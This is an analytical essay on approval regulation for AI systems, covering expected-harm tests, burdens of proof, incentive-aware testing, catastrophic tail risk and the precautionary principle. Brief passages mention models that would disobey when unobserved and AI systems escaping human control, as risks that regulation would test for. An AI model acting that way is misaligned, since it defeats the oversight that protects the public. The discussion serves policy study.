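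A significance level is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial, not the chance that an approved drug is useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work and trials detect 80 of them. At the 2.5% level, about 23 of the 900 useless drugs also pass, so 78% of the approved drugs work. At the 27.9% level, about 251 useless drugs pass, so only 24% of the approved drugs work if the trials still detect 80. Similarly, if only 2.5% of bad safeguards would pass a test, a safeguard that passes does not necessarily have a 97.5% chance of being good. Its chance of being good also depends on what share of the submitted safeguards are bad.

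Deciding whose losses to count is a matter of judgment. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests asking patients, since people with a serious disease and no good treatment may accept more uncertainty to get access earlier. That is easier to defend for a drug than for an AI system, because a patient who takes a useless drug has agreed to try it, while most victims of an AI-assisted fraud never agreed to the system's release. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) instead uses the applicant's costs and revenues. It sets the level at roughly the cost of the trial divided by four times the revenue from approval, to discourage companies from submitting drugs they expect to fail.

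Even Montazerhodjat and Lo's method assumes that the drug either does nothing useful or has one particular benefit. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to this way of framing the question in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026). He argues that effects vary between people and over time, and that the size of the average effect matters more than whether it is above zero. Calling an AI system "safe" raises the same problem.

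### What a fixed standard has in its favor

Many legal systems use a fixed standard of proof, even though the expected-harm method may be more accurate. There are four main reasons for this, some stronger than others.

A fixed standard is more predictable than a break-even probability. A developer who knows that it must show a 95% chance of safety can plan its tests before it builds anything, whereas a break-even probability depends on figures that an official may not settle until the end. A regulator can remove most of this difference by publishing in advance the values it will use for common harms and benefits. Fixed standards are also less predictable than they look. The CMA's guidelines set no market share above which a loss of competition counts as substantial, and the CMA reserves the right to depart from them where appropriate. Developers would also need to know whether the standard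 applies to each part of a safeguard or to the whole. If a safeguard needs three independent parts to work, and each has a 75% chance of working, every part meets a 50% standard but the whole safeguard has only a 42% chance of working. The CMA avoids this problem by applying its standard to the overall conclusion.

A fixed standard treats applicants equally in that each faces the same percentage, but it doesn't protect the public equally from every system. Under a 95% standard, a system that could do 100 million dollars of harm may leave an expected harm of up to 5 million, and a system that could do 100 billion may leave up to 5 billion. The expected-harm method treats applicants equally in another sense, by giving a dollar of expected harm the same weight for each of them. But it can be unfair too, because a benefit measured by what users would pay counts for more when the users are rich.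 A regulator who relies on such figures should say who gains and who bears the risk.

A finding that harm was more likely than not may be easier for judges to review than a chain of estimates about attackers and losses. The British record only modestly supports this argument. Under the fixed standard, the competition tribunal asks whether the CMA had a sufficient basis for its decision, and will not intervene merely because more inquiries would have been desirable. The law firm Freshfields calls the review of merger decisions very light-touch in practice. A written calculation would give a court more to examine, including the source of each number. It would also give a wealthy applicant more numbers to challenge, and a regulator with few staff might spend years defending them.

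The most persuasive of the four arguments is that people may adjust the numbers to get the result they want. An official who wanted to approve Application A would only have to raise the estimated benefit from 400 million to just over 500 million dollars, or cut the estimated harm from 5 billion to just under 4 billion. Honest estimates of AI harms can differ by far more than that. If experts put the harm in Application A anywhere from 2 billion to 20 billion dollars, the break-even probability would run from 80% to 98%. With a 90% chance that the safeguard works, the decision could then depend on whose estimate the official chose. Under a "more likely than not" test, anyone who wanted Application A refused would have to claim that a safeguard with a 90% chance of working would probably fail.

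A version of this argument is now under way in drug regulation. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, in which researchers combine new data with a prior based on earlier information. The guidance keeps the usual limit on false positives when the prior contains little information, but not when it contains a lot. Scott Evans and three colleagues objected that priors chosen by a drug's sponsor would make the results less objective. Gelman replied that sponsors already choose other parts of the analysis, such as the effect size they use to plan a trial, and that the remedy is to state the prior openly, justify it, and show how much it changes the results.

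His reply works for AI if somebody checks the justification. Otherwise, openness only lets people see that the applicant picked a convenient number. The official can make the figures harder to adjust by fixing the method and the main values before seeing the application, and by showing how much each figure would have to change to reverse the decision. A fixed standard needs the same discipline, because an applicant can argue over what "safe" means or which tests to count, but it leaves fewer things to argue about.

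### When either method will do

A regulator can use expected harm and a standard of proof interchangeably if the applications have similar ratios of harm to benefit and the regulator sets the standard to match that ratio. The possible harms must also be similar enough in severity that a single finding does not cover very different disasters.

Suppose a regulator handles systems that each bring a benefit of 400 million dollars and, if the safeguard fails, do between 4 billion and 6 billion dollars of harm. Approving a system breaks even when the probability that its safeguard works is between 90% and 93.3%, depending on the harm. A fixed standard of 92% will sometimes give the wrong verdict, but no such mistake costs more than 80 million dollars in expected value. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for a rule that everyone can understand and that costs less to apply. Under a 50% standard,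 a single approval could have an expected loss of up to 2.6 billion dollars.

According to Frontier Economics, Jacques Crémer and his colleagues recommended something similar for competition law. They wanted lawmakers to use general lessons from calculating the expected cost of error to design workable legal tests, and advised authorities not to do the calculation in every case. For AI, this would mean making the difficult estimates once for each class of system, then applying a standard suited to that class, which would be higher where the potential harm is greater.

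An official also doesn't need an exact ratio of harm to benefit when every plausible ratio leads to the same decision. A safeguard with a 99.5% chance of working passes if the potential harm is up to 200 times the benefit. If nobody can make a case for a ratio above 50, the safeguard passes without a more exact figure.

Applications A and B should not be in the same class, even though they bring the same benefit, because their ratios of harm to benefit differ by a factor of ten and no single standard gives the right answer for both. An official may discover this only after estimating the harm, so even a regulator who prefers fixed standards needs a rough estimate of the harm to decide which standard applies.

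## Decide who must produce the evidence

Suppose the developers of Applications A and B give the official benefit and harm figures but have never tested their safeguards. The official can still calculate expected harm by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. Expected harm is then $2.5 billion for A and $250 million for B. Each has a benefit of $400 million, so the official would refuse A and approve B without any evidence that B's safeguard works.

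B's developer would have no reason to run a test, because it could get approval without one and a bad result would only hurt its chances. Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to test, because B stays off the market until the developer produces evidence.

The official can also work out what the evidence is worth to the public. On the same assumption, there is a 20% chance that B's safeguard fails more than 80% of the time, in which case B would do more harm than good. Refusing it would then save 50 million dollars on average, so a perfect test of B is worth 20% of that, or 10 million. For A the figure is 16 million, because a test has an 8% chance of revealing a system worth 200 million on average. The official can use these figures to decide how much testing to ask for, but they don't give the developer a reason to test or to report the results.

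### Why developers usually bear the burden

Developers know more about their systems than officials do and can test them more cheaply. If silence counts against them, they also have a reason to share what they know. Suppose a third of developers have found that their safeguard fails 5% of the time, a third 20% and a third 60%. If an official assumes that every silent developer's safeguard fails at the average rate of 28%, the developers at 5% will show their results. The average among the rest then rises to 40%, so the developers at 20% will show theirs too. The official can infer that any developer who is still silent has a safeguard that fails 60% of the time.

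An official can infer bad test results from a developer's silence only if the developer has run tests and cannot fake their results. A developer that has never tested its safeguard has no results to hide, so the official learns nothing from its silence. A burden of proof gives that developer a reason to test the safeguard.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) turns this idea into a rule for advanced AI. A regulator would set a limit for each kind of risk, and developers would have to show that their activities keep the risk below it. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. Nuclear regulators already expect a reactor's designers to show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years.

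Developers could offer three kinds of technical evidence:

- **Behavior.** Testers check what the model does, including when people try to make it misbehave.
- **Internal workings.** Developers show that they understand how the model reaches its answers. They might have to examine 100 models that behave identically in a test and pick out those that would disobey if nobody were watching.
- **Training.** Developers give mathematical guarantees about how they built the system.

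The company would also have to show that it protects its models from theft, has a strong safety culture and can respond to emergencies.

In 2024, developers could supply little beyond the first kind. *Affirmative safety* acknowledges that research on models' internal workings could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The proposed limits are also incomplete because they don't specify a time period. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per day is about 1 in 270 per year.

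A regulator can split the burden of proof between the developer and the government. A government may know more than a developer about criminals and hostile states, so it could estimate how many attacks to expect and leave the developer to prove how well the safeguard stops them.

### One-sided evidence

A developer who produces the evidence can choose which evidence to show. If a worthless safeguard has a 3% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer who privately runs ten independent tests has a 26% chance of getting at least one pass. An official who sees only that pass will be badly misled.

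Regulators struggle with missing evidence even for medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that companies leave many important drug trials unreported. It also cites a study of drugs approved in the United States in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research. AI developers have similar reasons to withhold information and can test a model on their own computers without involving a hospital or a patient.

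An official can reduce the problem by requiring developers to register each test before running it and to report every result. Developers still decide which tests to register, so someone else needs to look for missing tests.

In their 2024 report on safety cases, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommended having outside experts argue, in a "risk case", that the system is dangerous. The official would then weigh the risk case against the safety case.

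In the earlier example for Application A, a 5% chance that the developer's argument was unsound raised the failure probability from 0.1% to about 2.6%, and A still passed. Suppose an outside expert shows that the testers never tried a common type of attack, which raises the chance that the argument is unsound to 20%. The failure probability becomes about 10%, the expected harm rises to 504 million dollars, and A fails. The expert changed the result by showing that the developer's evidence was weaker than it looked, without having to break the safeguard.

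An expert's ability to make a risk case depends on their access to the model. An expert who can only send it ordinary requests may find no problems, and the developer could then present the lack of criticism as further evidence of safety.

### If nobody can prove that a system is safe

The most serious objection to putting the burden on developers is that nobody knows how to prove an advanced AI system safe, so the rule would amount to a ban. Whether it would depends on the standard of proof. Ruling out an 8% failure rate for Application A requires 36 trials without a failure, which might take a few weeks. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 such trials, and nobody can run realistic trials of a biological attack, so the stricter standard would be close to a ban.

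A ban may be right for some systems, but a regulator who wants one should announce it so that developers don't spend years preparing evidence for an approval they cannot get.

Some supporters of the idea would prefer the term "burden of evidence", since "proof" suggests certainty. The developer might report how much effort it put into attacking its own safeguard and what it found. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) describes a similar distinction that lawyers make between the burden of production, which is how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default, and the burden of persuasion, which is how convincing the evidence must be.

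An official could combine a burden of production with the expected-harm method. The developer would have to submit the results of specified tests before the official considered the application. The official would then estimate the failure probability from all the evidence and compare expected harm with benefit. Application B could pass despite a 60% failure probability, as long as its developer had measured that probability properly. A developer could satisfy a vague burden of production by spending heavily on poor tests, so the regulator has to specify what the tests must measure.

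A rule that developers can meet may still favor some of them for reasons unrelated to safety. If an application needs thousands of pages of documents, large companies will manage it more easily than small ones. Developers may also choose to prove something narrow and easy, such as that a model never uses a particular insult.

Careless developers might also overtake careful ones that are waiting for approval. If both need approval from the same regulator, the careless developers should find it harder to get, which would help the careful ones. But the rule does not restrain developers outside the regulator's reach, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that countries whose requirements are cheaper to meet might attract AI laboratories. They also note that European drug regulators, once less strict than American ones, moved toward the American approach, and many observers now consider them stricter.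 This precedent is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous AI model released in one country can cause harm everywhere, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it.

### Discouraging bad projects without losing good ones

A burden of proof also affects which systems developers build. Kaplow argues that in many court cases, such effects on behavior should determine how much evidence a court requires. A court that fines a company for a past act cannot undo the act, but the prospect of a fine deters other companies from harmful acts. It also deters some from useful acts for which a court might fine them by mistake.

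The best evidence threshold depends on how many harmful acts it deters, how many useful acts it discourages, and how large the harms and benefits of those acts are. The probability that a particular defendant did something harmful is a poor guide to setting it. If deterrence worked perfectly, nobody would commit harmful acts, so every finding of liability would be a mistake even though the courts were achieving their purpose.

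That argument does not carry over directly to approving an AI system. Kaplow analyzes licences separately because they regulate future conduct, and a refusal prevents the harm itself. He compares the decision to a doctor's choice of treatment, which depends on three things:

1. how many of the applications are harmful and how many are harmless;
2. how well the evidence distinguishes between them;
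3. how much the public gains when an official refuses a harmful application, and loses when an official refuses a harmless one.

An examiner should therefore demand stronger evidence of safe driving from someone who will transport hazardous substances than from an ordinary driver. The probability of harm does matter in this setting, and Kaplow's method is close to comparing expected harm with benefit.

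But developers decide what to build long before they apply. Kaplow gives drug approval as an example of a mixed case, because the approval standard influences which drugs companies research. In such cases, he adds the standard's effects on earlier decisions to the direct effects of approval and refusal.

Suppose a stricter standard would lead ten developers with sound safeguards and five with worthless ones to abandon projects that the regulator would otherwise have approved. With the figures from Application A, the public loses 4 billion dollars in benefits from the ten good projects and avoids a net loss of 23 billion from the five bad ones. With the figures from Application B, it loses the same 4 billion but avoids a net loss of only 500 million. The stricter standard is worthwhile for systems like A but a mistake for systems like B, even though it discourages the same developers in both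 cases.

### How strict a test must be to keep bad applications away

A developer might submit a safeguard that it knows to be worthless and hope to pass by luck. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, work out when this pays. A company knows whether its product works and decides whether to pay for a test. If the product passes, the company earns the profit from approval, and if it fails, the company loses the cost of the test. A company with a worthless product will stay away if:

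chance that a worthless product passes × profit from approval < cost of the test

If approval earns a developer $300 million and the test costs $10 million, the developer can expect to profit from submitting a worthless safeguard that has more than about a 3.3% chance of passing. As the profit from approval rises, that chance must be lower to deter such submissions.

| Chance that a worthless safeguard passes | Expected gain from submitting it if approval earns $300 million | Expected gain if approval earns $3 billion |
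|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$5 million | +$140 million |
| 3% | −$1 million | +$80 million |
| 1% | −$7 million | +$20 million |
| 0.2% | −$9.4 million | −$4 million |

The same 5% test can therefore be adequate for one product but not for another. In an example from Bates and colleagues, the test costs $10 million and passes 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval earns $100 million, companies with ineffective drugs don't apply, so every approved drug works. If approval earns $1 billion, all the companies with ineffective drugs apply. If there are 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones, 56% of the approved drugs are then ineffective.

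Bates and colleagues applied the calculation to simplified versions of the US drug rules, assuming that the trials cost 50 million dollars. If approval requires two successful trials, a company loses money on average by submitting a placebo that would earn 10 billion dollars if approved, but gains an average of 13 million if the placebo would earn 100 billion. Under a much looser protocol, which requires only one success in two trials, the company gains an average of 444 million by submitting the placebo that would earn 10 billion.

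This is also a problem for Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat's recommendation to accept much weaker evidence for drugs against the deadliest diseases. Bates and colleagues point out that the recommendation does not account for how companies would respond. At a significance level of 27.9%, a company that spends 50 million dollars on trials could profit from submitting a useless drug if approval would earn it more than about 180 million.

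The 3.3% limit does not depend on the size of the harm, because a developer who thinks only about profit ignores harm to other people. If approval earns the developers of Applications A and B 300 million dollars each, the same limit applies to both. Bates and colleagues show that a test that makes worthless products unprofitable is the safest choice for a regulator who has no idea how many applicants have them. With any looser test, enough worthless applications could make the approval system do more harm than good. A regulator who knows such applications are rare might do better with a looser test.

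Harm matters again once developers are unsure whether their own safeguards work. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* covers this case. If applicants as a group expect at least to break even, the share of approved products that are worthless is at most:

chance that a worthless product passes × profit from approval ÷ cost of the test

At the 3.3% limit this maximum is 100%, so the limit gives no protection. Suppose a worthless safeguard always fails in use and a sound one always works. Application A is worth approving only if its failure probability is below 8%. To guarantee that, the regulator must let a worthless safeguard pass no more than 0.27% of the time. Application B is worth approving up to a failure probability of 80%, so the regulator can let a worthless safeguard pass up to 2.7% of the time. These guarantees cover the worst case, and a looser test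 might work well if most applicants have good safeguards.

A regulator can also leave the test as it is and change the company's profit or cost. Bates and colleagues propose letting a company earn more as its evidence gets stronger. If a worthless safeguard has a 5% chance of passing a 10 million dollar test, capping the profit at 200 million dollars removes the expected gain from submitting it. Fining the company for failure also works. A fine of 20 million dollars per failed application raises the 3.3% limit to about 9.4%.

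The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and penalties for knowingly submitting bad products, all of which would deter some applicants. But it also assumes the company gets only one attempt. Repeating an AI test can cost very little, so the limit has to apply to the developer's chance of passing across all its attempts.

Expensive tests also keep good products away. If a sound safeguard has an 80% chance of passing a $10 million test, its developer will apply only if approval earns more than $12.5 million. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) counts it as an error when a company never submits an effective product, and gives the example of drugs for rare diseases, whose revenue may be too low to justify the test. A useful AI system for a small group could have the same problem. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that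 the regulator's error rate also depends on companies' attitudes to risk. A cautious company may decline a test that would be profitable on average, while a start-up facing bankruptcy may take one that would be unprofitable on average.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI

In these models, a regulator can identify the product, see the tests and stop an unapproved release. Carpenter and Ezell examine whether a regulator could do the same for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product before a further step, such as release, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

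| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that people can retrain or build into other tools |
| Known companies | A manageable number | A few large developers, but many others who adapt and deploy models |
| Measurable risks | Mostly known harms, such as liver damage | Some harms that nobody has seen or imagined |
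| Tests it can observe | Registered trials involving outside professionals | Tests that a company can run privately |
| Control over unapproved products | Insurers and doctors help to keep them out | Large training runs may be detectable, but smaller or foreign projects may not be |

Approval requirements are best suited to the largest developers. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and the firms that sell them computing power may notice large training runs. A company that expects to seek approval repeatedly also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Drug companies depend on future products for much of their profit, and AI developers that keep releasing new models are in a similar position.

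Such a regulator can also get companies to test more than they otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell attribute this result partly to a 2019 model by Henry and Ottaviani, in which an applicant pays for tests that an evaluator can observe. The applicant would release the product on weaker evidence than the evaluator requires, so it has to keep testing.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its safeguard is sound and would release the system immediately if it could. If the safeguard is unsound, each day of testing has a 10% chance of exposing it. If the regulator requires a 92% chance that the safeguard is sound, the developer needs 11 days of testing without a failure. If the regulator requires 99%, it needs 31. Longer testing exposes more unsound safeguards, but a developer may give up if the extra testing costs more than it expects to earn.

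Approval regulation fits AI less well where regulators cannot see the tests or do not know what to measure, which Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles. Fraud is common enough to measure, so a regulator could study a model's effect on it much as drug regulators study liver damage. No comparable records exist for an AI system that escapes human control. Approval regulation therefore works best for harms that regulators can already measure, and less well for the unprecedented disasters that lead many people to call for it.

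If a company retrains an approved model or removes part of its safeguard, the original tests may no longer apply. The regulator has to decide which changes require a new application. It may also need to place part of the burden of proof on the company that makes the change, though that company may lack the original developer's expertise and access to the model.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. American regulators could take harmful drugs off the market decades before they gained the power to review most drugs in advance, and the science of testing developed alongside that power. AI regulators could similarly begin by requiring developers to register models and report tests and accidents, then use what they learn to set standards for approval. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, a catastrophe could happen before regulators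 have learned enough to prevent it.

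## Allow for catastrophes and unreliable probabilities

The 5 billion dollars of harm in Application A comes from ransomware and fraud, which are common enough to measure. Suppose an expert warns that the system might also contribute to a disaster costing 100 trillion dollars, roughly what the world produces in a year. If approval raises the yearly chance of that disaster by 1 in 100,000, it adds 1 billion dollars to A's expected harm, twice as much as ransomware and fraud add. If the increase is only 1 in 10 million, it adds 10 million dollars.

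Application A fails the expected-harm test either way, so suppose its developer improves the safeguard until it has a 95% chance of working. The ordinary expected harm falls to 250 million dollars, which leaves a net benefit of 150 million. The official should then approve A if the added chance of disaster is below 1.5 in a million and refuse it if the chance is higher. Testing can't show whether the chance is above or below that threshold, so the decision may depend on a number that experts know only to within a factor of a hundred.

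### How much of the harm is in the tail

Whether an official can safely ignore losses above a certain size depends on how quickly the probability falls as the losses grow. In the table, a loss of 1 billion dollars has a 1% chance, and the probability of larger losses falls at one of two rates.

| Size of loss | Expected harm if each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely | Expected harm if each is a fifth as likely |
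|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 million | $80 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 million | $160 million |
| $100 trillion | $10 million | $320 million |
| Total | $60 million | $630 million |

An official who ignored losses above $1 trillion would count $40 million of the $60 million in expected harm in the middle column, but only $150 million of the $630 million in the last one. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundredth as likely, the total would be about $11 million, and the official could safely ignore losses above $10 billion. We can't tell from past accidents how quickly the likelihood falls as losses grow, because so few were this large.

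The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He called a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. He combined 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and got roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for the greenhouse gases that warming would release, he used 5% for more than 10°C and 1% for more than 20°C. He described these figures as "wildly uncertain" and argued that such uncertainty is unavoidable, because we have little evidence about events far outside our experience and the estimates therefore depend heavily on prior assumptions.

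In Weitzman's model, it is worth giving up almost anything to reduce the possible losses unless someone assumes a limit on how bad they can be. He set the limit using a figure like the value economists put on saving a life, but for the survival of civilization. The results depend heavily on that figure. He still used cost-benefit analysis, but argued that it deserves trust only if it includes outcomes very far into the tail. An official could apply this advice by calculating A's expected harm with the largest loss set at 1 trillion, 10 trillion and 100 trillion dollars. If the verdict changes, it depends on the tail.

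### Rules for a range of probabilities

Even without a worldwide disaster, an official may have only a range for the failure probability. Suppose that in a variant of Application A the probability is between 1% and 12%, and the harm if the safeguard fails is again 5 billion dollars. Approval then has an expected value of plus 350 million dollars at 1% and minus 200 million at 12%, while refusal is worth zero at both.

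*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) lists several rules for such decisions and matches them to what the decision-maker knows. A decision-maker who can assign probabilities can take an average. One who has only a set of possible probabilities can choose the option with the best expected value under the least favorable of them. One who has no probabilities can compare worst outcomes, or compare regrets, which measure how much worse each choice could turn out than the best alternative. The regret rule also works with a range of probabilities, by comparing expected values at its two ends.

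| Rule | Approval | Refusal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the range | +$75 million | 0 | Approve |
| Smallest possible regret | Regret of up to $200 million | Regret of up to $350 million | Approve |
| Worst probability in the range | −$200 million | 0 | Refuse |
| Worst outcome, ignoring probabilities | −$4.6 billion | 0 | Refuse |

The average gives equal weight to every failure probability from 1% to 12%, which yields 6.5% and an expected harm of 325 million dollars. Different weights can reverse the decision. If the true probability is either 1% or 12%, the official should refuse approval once the chance that it is 12% exceeds about 64%.

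The regret rule doesn't need these weights, and it favors approval because the largest possible regret is smaller. If the official approves and the true figure is 12%, the public is 200 million dollars worse off than under refusal, whereas if the official refuses and the true figure is 1%, the public misses out on 350 million dollars.

A weakness of this rule is that adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones, even though their outcomes stay the same. Suppose the official could also allow a limited release with 60% of the benefit and 10% of the harm, worth 235 million dollars at 1% and 180 million at 12%. The regret rule would choose the limited release, but it would also now rank refusal above full approval. The largest regret from approval rises to 380 million, because the limited release would have been much better at 12%, while the largest regret from refusal is still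 350 million.

An official who judges by the worst probability in the range acts as if the failure probability is 12%. The official will refuse whenever the upper end is above 8%, so opponents only have to persuade the official to widen the range. Like a burden of proof, the rule gives the developer a strong reason to test. But a regulator who uses it for every application will refuse many systems that would have done more good than harm.

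Ignoring probabilities entirely is much harder to justify here. An official who considers only the worst outcome would refuse this system even if its safeguard failed one time in a billion. The regret rule would also lead to refusal if the official ignored the probability range, because approval could lose 4.6 billion dollars while refusal could forgo at most 400 million. A rough range is still evidence, and in this example it is enough to change the regret rule's result from refusal to approval.

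### The precautionary principle

Judging by the worst case is close to some versions of the precautionary principle, which concerns what to do when science cannot yet show whether something is safe. A mild version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The words "cost-effective" leave room to weigh costs against benefits, so this version would not decide Application A.

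EU law goes further. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a court ruling that authorities must put health, safety and the environment before economic interests, and a Commission statement that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". Under this approach, an official might refuse Application B even though its benefit exceeds its expected harm.

Critics say that precaution can itself do harm. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that the principle could distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation, and recommends rules for specific uses of AI instead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises the more basic objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because refusing a technology also creates risks.

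Sunstein nevertheless defends a limited form of precaution, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that his principle would justify regulating AI to address existential risk, even without conclusive evidence of the threat. This argument supports taking some action, but not necessarily refusing a system. Sunstein notes that there are many ways to reduce the risks of climate change, and an official could likewise look for a less burdensome way to prevent the worst outcome before refusing an AI system.

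Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a stricter rule but apply it to fewer cases. They would forbid an action if it might cause ruin, meaning irreversible harm to a whole system, such as human extinction. The people who propose the action would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb and colleagues have three main arguments:

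- **Ruin lasts forever.** If the harm from ruin continues through all future time, they argue, its total is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite, so no finite benefit can justify the risk.
- **Small risks add up.** Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined. After about 46,000 times, the chance is 99%.
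- **Evidence comes too late.** People can learn from an ordinary accident and prevent the next one, but nobody gets to learn from extinction. Doubts about the models that predict a disaster are therefore a reason for more caution, because the true risk could be higher than predicted.

Taleb and colleagues would leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis because its accidents are local and well studied. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. By this reasoning, an AI model is more like nuclear power if its developer can switch it off, and more like the crops if anyone can copy its weights. But the rule would apply to either kind of model only if it could cause ruin, and a $5 billion loss from ransomware and fraud would not qualify.

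The argument from infinite harm would rule out nearly every decision, because almost any decision has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. AI has no comparable record, so somebody would have to decide whether a proposed path from an AI system to extinction is realistic enough to count, which is a judgment about probability.

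Their point about small risks adding up is more useful to an approval official, who has to watch the total risk from AI as well as the risk each system adds. If each of 100 systems adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 years is nearly 5%.

### Refusal can lead to disaster too

Refusing to approve an AI system might keep it from people who would have used it to design a vaccine during a pandemic or repair software that runs hospitals. Suppose approving Application A would add a 1 in a million yearly chance of causing a 100 trillion dollar disaster, but would also remove a 1 in a million yearly chance of a different disaster of the same size. Each chance represents an expected loss of 100 million dollars a year, so the two cancel out. An official who counted only the disaster that A might cause would overstate its expected harm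 by 100 million dollars a year.

An official who considered only the worst outcome could not choose between approval and refusal, since either could end in an equally large disaster. The argument from infinite harm has the same problem. If causing extinction is an infinite loss, preventing it is an infinite gain, and the difference between them is undefined.

Some people may still think that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but doctors systematically prefer the first, which kills nobody directly. Beckers and colleagues calculate that the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20%. An official who shares the doctors' view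 could give extra weight to harm that an approval causes, but should state that weight openly, because it means accepting more deaths overall whenever the numbers are not equal.

The two tails may also differ in how easily an official can correct a mistake. An official who refuses a system can usually approve it later, but one who approves it cannot always undo the release. Claims that a system would prevent disasters, like claims about its ordinary benefits, need the same kind of evidence as claims that it would cause disasters, including evidence about who would use the system and what they could do without it.

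### Whether AI risk estimates are good enough to use

These methods all need some idea of the probabilities, and many experts doubt that anyone can estimate them well for AI. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues from the OECD and elsewhere asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about risk thresholds | Average rating |
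|---|---|
| Companies should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a system | 1.22 |
| Cost-benefit analysis should help set risk thresholds | 0.59 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

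On average, the experts wanted officials to use risk estimates despite their flaws, but did not support automatic refusal based on them. The average of 0.00 for automatic refusal could mean that most experts were undecided or that they were evenly split. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative.

Participants at a 2025 meeting at the AI Action Summit, organized by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit, raised similar doubts. According to a blog post on OECD.AI, some said that advanced AI is too new to have much accident data and has too many uses for anyone to estimate its risks easily. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits on its risks. That is a good reason to start estimating, but it doesn't make early estimates accurate. Participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger,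 because there is much more evidence about cybercrime than about AI systems acting on their own.

Khlaaf and West (2025) are more critical in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They write mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure, and argue that AI companies make safety claims nobody can verify, based on hypothetical scenarios instead of evidence about a particular use. They still want numerical limits on risk, but they want the public to set them through democratic institutions, as limits that engineers must then meet. Their example is a scale engineers use for safety functions. The lowest level allows a function to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. Application A's safeguard, which has a 10% failure probability, would only just reach the lowest level, and B's would not reach it.

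Khlaaf and West also draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks but let others decide which are acceptable. Starr associated autocracy with treating an accident's harm to society as simply proportional to its expected direct harm. This is a fair warning about the expected-harm test, which can make a political choice look like arithmetic. An elected legislature could reduce the problem by setting the values that officials assign to different harms.

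The strongest doubts about probability estimates concern human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe such estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Forecasters usually rely on similar past events or a well-tested theory, but they have neither for extinction caused by AI.

People who build quantitative models reply that they can combine judgment with whatever data exists and show how uncertain the result is. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts gave a range and said how confident they were that it contained the true value. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting with such judgments and updating them with test results. It acknowledges that experts may overestimate risks recently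 in the news.

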